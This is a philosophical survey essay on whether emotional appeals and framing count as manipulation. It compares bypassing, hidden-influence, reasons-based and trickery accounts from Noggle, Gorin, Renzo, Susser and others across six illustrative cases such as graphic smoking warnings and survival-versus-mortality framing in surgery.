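# Emotional Appeals and Framing in Theories of Manipulation: Reasons or Mere Levers

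## What counts as an emotional appeal, a frame and a reason

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which works by argument and evidence, and from coercion, which works by force or by threats too serious to refuse. They disagree about what manipulation is. The disagreement matters in practice because many writers on medicine and law hold that consent obtained by manipulation does not count, and critics accuse advertisers and politicians of manipulating people. Emotional appeals and frames are among the hardest cases, because a frightening picture or a carefully chosen description can show people something that matters to their choice, but can also push them towards a choice without showing them anything.

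The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, introduces the subject with an imaginary example. Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X instead, and has already tried giving her reasons, without success. Without resorting to force, he could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, threaten to sulk, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or heighten her fear of something about Y. Several of these tactics have everyday names, such as "guilt trip" and "emotional blackmail". Irving is the influencer, the person who tries to change what another thinks, feels or does, and Tonya is the target.

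In debates about free will, "manipulation" refers to something much more drastic, in which a neurological engineer or a supernatural being reprograms most of a person's mind at once. Irving does not reprogram Tonya's mind, and she can still think while he manipulates her, which is partly why it is hard to say what he does to her thinking.

### Defining manipulation and judging it

Whether Irving manipulates Tonya is a separate question from whether he wrongs her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. Few philosophers answer both at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, the way "murder" means wrongful killing. Allen Wood objects to such definitions because moral argument ought to point to facts about a situation that explain why we condemn it, and a word that already contains the condemnation cannot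 do that. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, apply the objection to social media. Someone who asks what is wrong with social media learns something from being told that it can be manipulative, but would learn much less if "manipulative" already meant "wrong". They also discuss Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have called security, which many onlookers would applaud.

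One can reply that the politician still did the heckler a small wrong, which the peaceful outcome outweighed. In a more extreme example, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Hardly anyone would condemn him on balance. Some philosophers think he should still have preferred a non-manipulative method, had one been available. They hold that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Others hold that it is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it, which a case like this one removes altogether, so Irving has nothing to regret.

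The answers to the two questions constrain each other. If manipulation included every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then nobody could legitimately influence anyone except by rational persuasion. Few would accept that. It is safer to settle what Irving did before judging him, because saying that he gave her no reason does not yet accuse him of wrongdoing.

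### Reasons and causes

A reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief, a feeling or an action. People also use the word for whatever explains what someone did, even if it doesn't favour doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, and even infidelity would hardly have favoured killing her, so there is no normative reason for the killing, no fact that favours it. Othello does have a motivating reason, something that in his own eyes favours the act, which is her supposed infidelity. There are also explanatory reasons, which help us understand why he did it, and one of these is that he was jealous. Jealousy moved Othello, but he did not weigh it as a consideration in favour of killing her.

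The entry covers only action, but the distinction also applies to belief and feeling. The fact that a bridge is rotten is a reason to believe it will collapse and a reason to be afraid of it. Dizziness might cause the same fear in someone crossing a sturdy bridge, but it would not give them a reason to be afraid.

Philosophers disagree about whether a reason must be a fact. Bernard Williams imagined a man who orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, whatever he believes. Perspectivists hold that he does, because he reasonably but falsely believes it is a gin and tonic. The disagreement bears on manipulation because an influencer can pass off as a reason something that isn't one, as Iago did with Othello.

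Influencers can also create new reasons. *Giving Practical Reasons* starts with an author who asks an uninterested colleague to read a draft. The request gives the colleague a reason to read it that they did not have before. This differs from pointing out a fact that already counted in favour of reading. Irving's threat to sulk also changes the situation, since Tonya now has something to lose by doing Y, but it does not change the merits of Y.

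### Psychological levers

The other half of the contrast is the lever, an image from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). The word "manipulation" suggests that the influencer treats a person as a machine and works by "adjusting her psychological levers". Noggle names three: belief, desire and emotion. A swindler who poses as a police officer works on belief. Satan works on desire when he reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, and Iago works on emotion when he plays on Othello's anger and jealousy. In all three cases the influencer acts on the target from the inside. Noggle compares this to riding a horse or driving a car, and contrasts it with herding cattle, where one limits where the animals can go by changing their surroundings.

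Noggle uses the image of a lever neutrally. A friend who passes on a useful fact adjusts the lever of belief, and this is unobjectionable. Contrasting levers with reasons requires a narrower sense, in which a lever is a means of moving someone that works whether or not it shows them a reason. Subliminal advertising would be a pure example if it worked as popular accounts claim, because a hidden message would make people buy a drink whether or not there was any reason to buy it. Most real influence is less pure. The same frightening words can work as a lever on one listener and alert another to a danger, or do both to the same person at once.

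### Emotional appeals

An emotional appeal is an attempt to influence someone by arousing or calming an emotion. Research on public health campaigns describes such appeals by both the content of the message and the feeling it is meant to produce, as *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements* does for fear and humour. A fear appeal stresses the threat to people who ignore the advice. A guilt appeal, according to the meta-analysis *When guilt works*, should lead people to appraise a situation in a way that makes them feel guilty and also help them cope with the guilt. Hope appeals stress that action can succeed, and *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication and Emotional Appeals* adds that they can be empowering when accompanied by practical advice.

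These definitions are for people who design messages, and they leave open whether the audience has any reason to feel the intended emotion. That depends on whether the emotion is fitting. An emotion fits when its object has the feature the emotion presents it as having and the feeling is proportionate. Fear of a rotten bridge fits, but terror of a bridge that merely creaks is out of proportion. A fitting emotion may still be morally wrong to feel, as envy of a rival may be even when the rival has something good that the envious person lacks.

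*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes feelings by their source. Integral affect is part of how a person pictures the option in front of them, while incidental affect, such as a mood, has nothing to do with the decision. Dread of an operation is integral to deciding whether to have it. An incidental emotion can still fit its object. Grief at a friend's death is fitting, but it has no bearing on which car the mourner should buy.

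### Frames

A frame is the way someone describes an option or a fact, or the aspect of it that they emphasise. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, divides frames into equivalence frames and emphasis frames. Equivalence frames are descriptions that are true in exactly the same circumstances. Brugman's example is saying that two-thirds of voters favour a policy or that one-third oppose it, though the two descriptions match only if no voter is undecided. Equivalent frames can also use different units. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, mention an experiment in which people gave more support to an education initiative described as costing $250 a month than to one described as costing $3,000 a year.

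Emphasis frames select different facts. A politician can present homelessness as depriving children of safe housing or as raising the cost of emergency services. Both may be true and neither follows from the other, so an audience that hears only one lacks a relevant fact. When two frames are equivalent, an audience that hears one can work out the other by arithmetic, although researchers disagree about whether the speaker's choice between them carries information of its own. Some emphasis frames are easy to mistake for equivalent ones. Sahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people read that keeping a pollution rule would bring jobs and others read that dismantling it would eliminate jobs. These are separate predictions, since one could come true without the other.

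*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker, Sox et al., 1982) provides the best-known medical evidence on equivalent frames. The researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw the outcomes as probabilities of living, others as probabilities of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, when the figures were about living, so medical training evidently did not remove the effect. The researchers also varied whether they named the treatments and whether they gave life expectancy or cumulative probabilities. These changes affected choices too, but they alter what the reader knows, and switching from probabilities of living to probabilities of dying does not obviously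 do so.

A frame can be an emotional appeal. Sahn and colleagues gave a national sample of American adults facts about school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution or access to hospital care, and worded each fact either positively or negatively. For example, people who read how many Americans lacked safe water reported more worry and anger than people who read how many had it, and they judged the problem more serious and more deserving of government attention. Other participants read about policies to address these problems, and their support did not differ by whether a policy was described as bringing more good outcomes or fewer bad ones.

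### Six cases

Accounts of manipulation differ more sharply over particular cases than their definitions suggest. On some accounts, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. On others, it tricks people into mistakes, and on others still, manipulators do not care whether they reveal reasons. These accounts can be compared on the same six cases.

In FAMINE, an example from Noggle, one person reminds another of starving children in Rwanda and describes their plight in vivid detail. The speaker aims to make the listener sad enough to give the children's suffering what the speaker takes to be its proper moral weight.

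In a case called WARNING, a health campaign shows a smoker a graphic picture of the damage smoking does. The smoker already knows about the damage, and the picture adds no new information.

In the case called GUILT, Irving makes Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y. In one version Y is seriously wrong, and in the other Y is harmless and Irving simply wants her to do X.

In LAYOFF, another of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious because her employer may be considering a large lay-off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to spend the holidays with, Jack reminds her of the possible lay-off so that her anxiety will make her give in.

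In CLINIC, an adviser talks to a patient about a treatment after which one patient in twenty recovered. To raise hope, the adviser dwells on the one who recovered. Unlike the other cases, this one is invented for the comparison.

**SURGERY.** A surgeon thinks an operation is the best choice for a patient. To persuade the patient to have it, the surgeon says "90% survive" rather than "10% die".

In each case, does the influencer show the target a reason, or only move them?

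## The view that manipulation bypasses reason

According to the bypassing account, manipulators influence people by getting around their reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes this idea, together with the related idea that manipulators subvert reasoning, as the closest thing philosophers have to a dominant view. If the bypassing account is right, an emotional appeal or frame is manipulative if it works only as a lever, but not if it shows people reasons.

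The account has several strengths. Rational persuasion gives people considerations to weigh, so if manipulation is something else, it is natural to suppose that it does not engage the target's reasoning. The account also fits the clearest imaginable cases, such as subliminal advertising, which almost everyone would call manipulation if it really worked. Finally, it helps explain why people object to manipulation. On many conceptions of autonomy, people govern their own lives by reflecting critically on what motivates them, and they cannot reflect on an influence that never passes through their thinking.

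Gorin suspects that a moral assumption adds to the view's appeal. People regard manipulation as objectionable and rational persuasion as harmless or even admirable, and infer that no influence can be both manipulation and rational persuasion. The inference fails if someone can use a good argument to manipulate, and Gorin tries to show that people can.

"Bypassing" reason could mean that the target does not deliberate at all, that the target is unaware of the influence, or that something other than a reason enters the target's deliberation. These meanings give different results in the six cases.

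### Influence without deliberation

On the strictest reading, one person manipulates another only by producing behaviour with no input from deliberation. The usual examples are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning, as popularly imagined. Philosophers have invented purer examples, such as one by Alfred Mele that Gorin retells, in which a dean wants an academic named Beth to be more industrious and hires psychologists who brainwash her. They remove the values that held her back and implant those of a tireless scholar. Eric Cave, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, adds appeals to unconscious motives, but does not hold that all manipulation is of this kind.

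That is wise, because the strict reading excludes almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Tonya keeps thinking no matter which tactic Irving tries, and so do the targets in all six cases. The smoker in WARNING looks at the picture and thinks about smoking, and the patient in SURGERY considers the odds. Jill, in LAYOFF, is anxious, but she still discusses the holidays with Jack and decides to give in. The strict reading implies that even Jack does not manipulate his target, so it is too narrow to be of much use.

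The strict reading may also be too broad. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, points out that intoxicating people or hitting them on the head can stop them from deliberating, but is obviously not manipulation. A defender could reply that a blow to the head only disables people, whereas a subliminal message steers them. But then the absence of deliberation is at most part of what makes the subliminal message manipulative. Renzo himself holds that manipulators steer people by using their deliberation.

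### Hidden influence

People can deliberate without noticing what is influencing them. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as covert influence, meaning that the target does not know or understand how the influencer is affecting them. The best-known recent version is in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person makes decisions. An influence is covert if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

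Susser and colleagues start from how people feel when they learn that someone has manipulated them. They feel "played", because they realise that they did not understand their own motives at the time. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, so targets can take them into account and mention them when explaining the decision, which they cannot do when the influence is hidden. This applies to emotions as well as beliefs, since an influencer can covertly tempt people or make them feel guilty.

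This view also provides a test for whether a nudge is manipulative. A nudge is a deliberate change to how a choice is presented, made to influence what people choose. Susser and colleagues do not think nutrition labels are manipulative, because labels are in plain view and help people reflect. They think putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it relies on a bias and works outside the diner's awareness, though it might still be justified.

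By the same test, SURGERY looks like manipulation. The patient hears the figure and could work out that 10% die without noticing that the word "survive" has tilted the decision. Whether the word also tells the patient something is a separate dispute. CLINIC is similar if the patient does not realise that hearing so much about one recovery has made recovery seem likelier. In LAYOFF, the answer depends on whether Jill sees why Jack has brought up her job. WARNING and FAMINE normally count as innocent, because a health campaign openly tries to frighten smokers, and the listener in FAMINE can tell that the speaker wants to arouse pity. GUILT is more awkward, because the test implies that Irving does not manipulate Tonya if she can see what he is doing, whether Y is seriously wrong or perfectly harmless.

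Yet open guilt trips are among the tactics people most readily call manipulative. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York City, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows that this will make her feel extremely guilty, but he hides nothing from her, and she cancels.

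Susser and colleagues reply that they suspect the influencer in examples like this is usually trying to work covertly and failing. In their view, someone who often attempts manipulation is a manipulative person, but strictly speaking the manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it.

The reply is hard to extend to another case that Klenk takes from Gorin's work. Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, and Adams are competing for a promotion. Adams openly tries to make Wilson relapse by drinking in front of him, offering him drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness. At a stressful moment Wilson gives in, starts missing work and loses the promotion. Adams did not try to hide anything, so this cannot be a failed attempt at concealment. The main reason for thinking that hiddenness mattered was the value of knowing about the influence, but that knowledge did not protect Wilson.

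Klenk rejects the hidden influence account but explains its appeal. Manipulators and coercers both steer people, so an account of manipulation has to distinguish them. When the influence is open, it is unclear what is wrong if the target goes along willingly, and the influence looks like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly. Requiring manipulation to be hidden avoids this problem. But Wilson's relapse does not fit either option very well. Adams did not force Wilson to drink, yet it would be odd to say simply that Wilson drank willingly.

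Perhaps manipulation requires manipulators to hide only their intentions. Iago talks openly to Othello about Desdemona but conceals that he wants to destroy him. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield that they use methods which obscure their intentions and make them deniable. This condition covers more cases, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone has plain intentions, and so does Adams.

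### Non-rational influence

On the remaining reading, manipulation bypasses reason when something other than a reason affects the target's deliberation, even if the target knows exactly what the influencer is doing. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in this spirit that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This seems right about Adams, who leaves Wilson free to refuse every drink, and about LAYOFF, where Jack's remark about Jill's job has no bearing on whose family to visit.

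Unfortunately, it also covers the other five cases. If the picture in WARNING changes the smoker's mind, it does so without supplying new information. The same is true of the vivid detail in FAMINE, at least if the listener already knows how the children live, and of the adviser's emphasis in CLINIC if the patient knows the odds. If neither feelings nor wording can count as reasons, the guilt in GUILT and the word "survive" in SURGERY would be non-rational influences too.

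Few people would accept all of those verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they give no new information. Appeals to the Golden Rule often work by getting people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and it is hard to believe they are all manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview does not seem obviously manipulative either, even though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is normally like.

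One could call all of these harmless manipulation without contradiction. But one would then have to explain how harmless manipulation differs from the objectionable kind, which is the original question in different words.

A more promising response is that the reading depends on too narrow an idea of reason. Many philosophers reject a sharp separation of reason from emotion, and if pity can be a way of grasping that children are suffering, then someone who arouses pity may be engaging the listener's reason rather than bypassing it. FAMINE, WARNING and the Golden Rule then need not be manipulation. However, the adviser in CLINIC and Jack in LAYOFF also appeal to emotion, and nobody would want to excuse every emotional appeal just because emotion is part of reason. We still need to determine which emotional appeals are manipulative, and that is very close to the question the idea of bypassing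 reason was supposed to settle.

The entry, as revised in March 2026, presents this difficulty as one that persists across versions of the account. If bypassing reason means excluding deliberation, the account leaves out most manipulation. If it means any non-rational influence, the account also covers graphic warnings and moral appeals that seem innocent. If emotional appeals can be rational, defenders of the account still have to specify which ones are.

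This does not refute the bypassing account. A definition of theft has to rely on some account of property, and that does not make the definition useless. Likewise, a bypassing account could rely on a theory of when emotions respond to reasons. But whether an emotional appeal counted as manipulation would then depend mostly on the theory of emotion. Two people who agreed that manipulation bypasses reason could still disagree about FAMINE.

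### Manipulating people through their reasoning

Gorin's objection to the account, which does not depend on emotion, is that manipulation can work through people's reasoning. In his case Election, Jones is running for US President and needs substantial support from religious conservatives. He regularly invokes Scripture when arguing for his programme, although he is very sceptical about God, Scripture and these voters' other religious beliefs. They conclude that he is like them, and some vote for him as a result. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated them. Yet Jones's strategy requires them to treat his religious references as a reason to vote for him, relate that reason to their own values, and draw the conclusion he wants.

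Jones deceives the voters, but Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and deceivers usually rely on their victims to draw conclusions. Election is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that people do not reason when someone manipulates them. It is a much weaker counterexample to the hidden influence account, because the voters do not know why Jones quotes Scripture.

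An influencer need not say anything false, either. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey describes a speaker who gives reasons for a thesis they believe and can justify, but deliberately leaves out a truth for fear that it would mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. The listener reasons throughout, but from evidence the speaker has selected. Emphasis frames can work the same way.

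The natural fallback is the view that manipulators either bypass or subvert the target's reasoning. Gorin considers several versions of this view, and two of the cases involve fear and framing.

In Legislation, officials want to pass a bill that will tighten their grip on power and enrich their patrons. They first make frightening statements through a compliant media, knowing that an anxious public will welcome anything that looks like a security measure. The bill passes with little opposition. The officials interfere with people's reasoning by putting them in a state of mind in which they give too much weight to safety and do not assess the bill's other effects. This account improves on the bypassing view because it offers a way to tell one frightening message from another. The picture in WARNING also arouses fear, but a frightened smoker may assess the risks of smoking better than a calm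 one who has stopped thinking about them.

Such interference is not necessary, however. In Futile Treatment, Ms. Jackson is ninety, has about six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a non-life-threatening ailment. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, because other patients would benefit more, but does not want to hurt her by saying so. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. This is SURGERY in reverse. The doctor exploits a bias Ms. Jackson already had, rather than inducing a disabling emotion. Since she wants every chance of better health, the wording leads her away from her own goal, and Gorin accepts that in this sense the doctor subverts her reasoning.

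But a frame can also help someone towards their own goal. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who struggles to make the decision her considered judgements support. Her doctor uses the framing effect to get her to make it, and the frame stands in for the reasoning her illness has impaired. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing wrong. Others may feel that "manipulation" is the wrong word if the frame only helps her do what she would have chosen in better health. The example is therefore less decisive than Election, but it does show that someone can use a person's bias without defeating that person's purposes.

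### Worsening people's response to reasons

Even if manipulators do not bypass reason, they still seem in some way hostile to it. Several philosophers have tried to explain this hostility without appealing to bypassing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives three examples. Jason Hanna (2015) suggested that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin (2018) proposed that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages the target's rationality. Massimo Renzo (2025) argued that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short.

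Hanna's proposal handles the innocent examples well. A graphic warning or an appeal to the Golden Rule may use non-rational means, but under this proposal it is manipulation only if it makes deliberation worse, and it may well improve deliberation.

Renzo's account is the most developed of the three, and he explains the mechanism in an earlier version from 2021. People act on their apparent reasons, the considerations that seem to them to favour an action. Manipulators intentionally make these differ from the reasons people actually have, usually by first giving them beliefs, desires or emotions that they have no good reason to have. The target still makes the decision. Tom Sawyer's friends, for example, choose to spend the afternoon painting Aunt Polly's fence, but they do so because he pretends to enjoy the work. Renzo calls manipulation insidious because the harder the target tries to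 act on good reasons, the further astray they go.

The influencer must also intend the result. If a maid had accidentally left Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room and this had made Othello suspicious, she would have misled him but not manipulated him.

On this account, people can fall short in two ways. Someone might exploit a colleague's insecurity to make the colleague oppose an anti-discrimination policy that there is reason to support. Or someone might persuade the colleague to support the policy, but the colleague does so only to impress the boss. Renzo counts this as falling short too, because the colleague does the right thing for the wrong reason.

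This account draws finer distinctions among the six cases than any version of bypassing does. It separates the two versions of GUILT because guilt makes Tonya see a reason against Y, and that reason exists if Y is seriously wrong but not if Y is harmless. Jack manipulates Jill because her anxiety makes giving in seem more reasonable than it is. WARNING and FAMINE are not manipulation if the picture and the description bring people's feelings closer to what the facts support. The adviser in CLINIC manipulates the patient by intentionally making a slim chance look like a good one, but not by reminding a despairing patient that the chance exists. In SURGERY, even if the operation is best, the surgeon gets the patient to do the right thing for the wrong reason if the patient agrees because of the wording rather than the odds.

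### Which reasons count

These verdicts all assume that we know what reasons people have. The entry objects that there are many notions of reason, including objective and subjective, moral and prudential, and that these accounts are hard to evaluate until their defenders say which kinds of reason manipulators interfere with.

Renzo's 2021 paper offers a partial answer. Al, who dislikes Clint, gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb, so she reasonably believes she has a duty to kill Clint. Bianca responds faultlessly to the reasons her evidence gives her, so if those subjective reasons were the standard, Al would not have made her fall short. Renzo therefore measures her apparent reasons against her actual ones, which depend on the facts. If Al had believed the evidence too, he would have misled Bianca unintentionally, and so would not have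 manipulated her.

Choosing the facts as the standard does not settle which considerations matter, or how much. The example of the colleague works only if pleasing the boss is the wrong sort of reason for supporting the policy, but from a purely self-interested point of view it may be an excellent one. In FAMINE, a listener who gives away a large sum may come closer to doing what morality requires but further from doing what is best for herself. In SURGERY, a patient who dreads an early death above all may have reason to refuse an operation that the surgeon considers best on the basis of average life expectancy.

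An example from Gorin shows how much can depend on what counts as a reason. Jacques believes that without God his life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, and Jacques is convinced and kills himself. James has not led Jacques away from his reasons if these depend on Jacques's own beliefs and values, but he has if they include reasons that Jacques ought to have recognised and did not. Most people will want to say that James manipulated Jacques, but if they appeal to reasons he ought to have recognised, critics of any attempt at influence can do the same to overrule what its target cares about.

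Even the wider standard does not cover everything Gorin regards as manipulation. A candidate named Green cares only about global warming but knows she cannot win on that issue. She learns from polling experts what else voters want, adopts the most popular policies whether or not she supports them, and argues for them persuasively. Suppose these policies happen to be the right ones. Then people who vote for her because of them have good reason to do so and act for good reasons, so they do not fall short in either of Renzo's two ways. Gorin thinks Green still manipulates them. Not everyone will agree, since finding out what voters want is part of a politician's job. But if Gorin is right, the fault lies in how Green chose her arguments, because she would have argued just as persuasively for bad policies if those had been the popular ones.

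## The view that manipulation tricks people into mistakes

On a trickery account, manipulation is related to deception. A deceiver tries to give someone a false belief, while a manipulator tries to give them a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention. Only some emotions are faulty, so on this account only some emotional appeals are manipulative.

The main source of the account is Noggle's 1996 paper, which introduced the image of psychological levers. Noggle wanted to explain why very different tactics all count as manipulation. Deception could not be what they have in common, because some of his examples involve none. In one, an adult sulks until a friend, who already knew he was upset, gives in. In another, a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle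 proposed that in these cases, as in an ordinary swindle, someone tries to lead another person astray.

### Ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions

People can make mistakes only if there are standards they ought to meet. Noggle held that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, which people try to live up to and usually meet imperfectly. He thought that to act manipulatively is to try to move someone further from these ideals.

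Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them when, and only when, they are relevant. A charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on overheads keeps a relevant fact from donors. Someone can also distract a listener from relevant facts by flooding them with true but irrelevant details.

A person's desires should match what they believe they have most reason to do. A person is tempted when their strongest desire is for something else, and giving in is weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia. Skinner's urge to move towards the door was faulty in a related way, because he did not believe he had any reason to go there.

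The ideals for emotions are more complicated, because each emotion has its own conditions. Noggle suggested as a general rule that positive emotions such as joy and hope are appropriate when people believe that something they want is true or likely, and negative emotions such as fear and anger are appropriate when they believe it is false or unlikely. The beliefs behind an emotion should also be true. Othello's jealousy would be appropriate only if Desdemona were unfaithful, and she isn't. Iago knows this, so when he stirs up the jealousy he is trying to give Othello an emotion that he himself regards as unfounded.

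The general rule is rough. Taken literally, it implies that the patient in CLINIC should not hope at all, because recovery is unlikely, at one case in twenty. But people can sensibly hope for unlikely things, as long as they don't hope too confidently, so for CLINIC it makes more sense to ask how much hope the odds support.

An emotional appeal can be manipulative even when the underlying beliefs are true, as Noggle shows with a cancelled picnic. Peter, Paul and Mary have planned the picnic together, but Mary has to cancel. Some sadness or regret is appropriate, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, tries to make Peter angry with her instead. Peter need not believe anything false, since wanting the picnic and knowing it is off can lead to either sadness or anger. Anger is still the wrong response, so Paul is acting manipulatively.

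Noggle does not say when anger fits a situation and when only regret does. A natural explanation is that being angry at someone involves seeing them as having done something wrong, whereas Mary had no choice. But that explanation comes from a theory of anger, not from the account of manipulation. The trickery account therefore depends on a theory of when emotions fit, just as the bypassing account did once its defenders allowed that emotions can be rational. The trickery account does at least make clear that this theory must settle whether a given emotion, at a given strength, suits a given situation.

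### Emotions and attention

Noggle's other ideal for emotions is that they should make facts stand out to the extent that those facts are relevant to the situation. Fear, for example, draws attention to an approaching tornado, and joy to a winning lottery ticket. Noggle draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions limit the information people take into account, the conclusions they draw from it and the options they seriously consider. In de Sousa's phrase, emotions "set the agenda for belief and desires", and the choice of questions has a lot to do with the answers.

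An influencer can exploit this without changing any of the target's beliefs. Suppose Hansel wants to go out for Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They agree that taking turns is fair, and Hansel chose last time, so it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks anyway, though Gretel already knows what he prefers. He is playing on her sympathy so that she will give his preference more weight than she should.

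LAYOFF is similar. Jill's anxiety about her job may be entirely fitting, but Jack arouses it in a conversation where it is irrelevant. An account based only on whether an emotion fits its object would leave out this irrelevance.

It makes no difference whether Gretel or Jill sees what is going on. Noggle remarks that an attempt to tempt people or play on their emotions can be manipulative, and can succeed, even when they are fully aware of it. This gives the trickery account an advantage over the hidden influence account, which had difficulty with open guilt trips and with the rival who tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink. The name "trickery" is therefore slightly misleading, since the target of a trick normally does not see through it.

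### Counsel and manipulation

Since manipulation means trying to move people away from the ideals, using the same method to move them closer is not manipulation. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". A psychologist can use conditioning to give a patient desires that agree with the patient's own beliefs about what to do. This is therapy, but using conditioning to create desires that conflict with those beliefs would be manipulation. We could not draw this distinction by listing manipulative techniques, because the technique is the same in both cases.

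For Noggle, the relevant ideals are the ones the influencer believes are right for the target, just as whether someone is lying depends on what the speaker believes. On his view, the verdicts on the six cases therefore depend on what the influencers are trying to do. Other philosophers prefer a different standard.

Noggle himself gives FAMINE as an example of counsel, because the speaker wants the listener to feel only as sad as the speaker thinks the suffering warrants. WARNING is counsel too if the campaigners believe that smokers worry too little. The picture can be counsel even though it adds no information, because a smoker can know about the damage and still give it less attention than it deserves. If the campaigners wanted smokers to be more frightened than they themselves thought reasonable, the same picture would be manipulative.

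In GUILT, Irving counsels Tonya if he believes that Y is seriously wrong and wants her to feel as guilty as that warrants. He manipulates her if he knows that Y is harmless but tries to make her feel guilty anyway. In CLINIC, whether the adviser manipulates the patient depends on how she feels at the start and how the adviser wants her to feel at the end. If she has given up completely, the adviser corrects her despair by reminding her that one person in twenty recovered. But the adviser manipulates her by dwelling on that one recovery until she feels almost sure of her own, if the adviser knows such confidence is unwarranted.

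SURGERY is a harder case because the surgeon believes the operation is best. If the patient is fixated on the possibility of dying, the surgeon may say "90% survive" to restore a sense of proportion, and this would be counsel. But if the patient is already weighing the risk sensibly and is still inclined to refuse, a surgeon who chooses the word "survive" to make the risk feel smaller than it is would be manipulating the patient into what the surgeon considers the right decision. Noggle anticipated such cases in a footnote, where he says that putting someone into a faulty state as a step towards a better one is still manipulation, although it may sometimes be permissible.

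Most of these verdicts are easy to accept but hard to reach in practice. To find out whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, one would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concluded that teaching people to examine their own intentions would be better than blaming or punishing them for manipulating others. Anyone who wants to regulate emotional appeals will find this unsatisfying, since two advertisers could broadcast the same frightening film even if only one of them was manipulating viewers.

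The account also suggests why manipulation is wrong. Emotions attach people to what they care about, and being a rational agent involves trying to believe what is true and to act on one's own reasoning. Manipulators try to thwart these efforts, so in Noggle's view they treat their targets as less than persons.

### Bad reasons and bad outcomes

Claudia Mills defended a related account in 1995. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she wrote that a manipulator knowingly offers someone "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". She also held that manipulators treat reasons as causal levers, and care whether a reason will work rather than whether it justifies anything.

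Mills and Noggle largely agree about the manipulation of beliefs. But Noggle objected that Mills's definition does not cover some manipulation of desires and emotions, in which the influencer offers no reasons. Skinner's students gave him no argument for standing in the hallway, and Jack does not claim that a possible lay-off is a reason to visit his family. He only wants to make Jill too anxious to keep refusing. GUILT fits Mills's definition better, because in the version where Y is harmless, Irving presents it as wrong, which would be a reason against it if it were true. SURGERY is awkward for her, since a 90% survival rate is a good reason to have an operation. If the surgeon manipulates the patient, it must be through the effect of the wording, which Mills's definition does not mention.

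The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy would exclude manipulation, though he does not define it. He prohibits persuaders from appealing to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. The rule about emotions is stricter than Noggle's. A campaigner who has never smoked may think that smokers ought to be afraid without feeling any fear herself, and Noggle would not object to her frightening them.

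Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition is close to Noggle's but adds a condition about the target's interests. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically against the person's self-interest or likely to be so in the present context. She also requires that the target actually fall short, whereas Noggle counts a failed attempt as a manipulative act.

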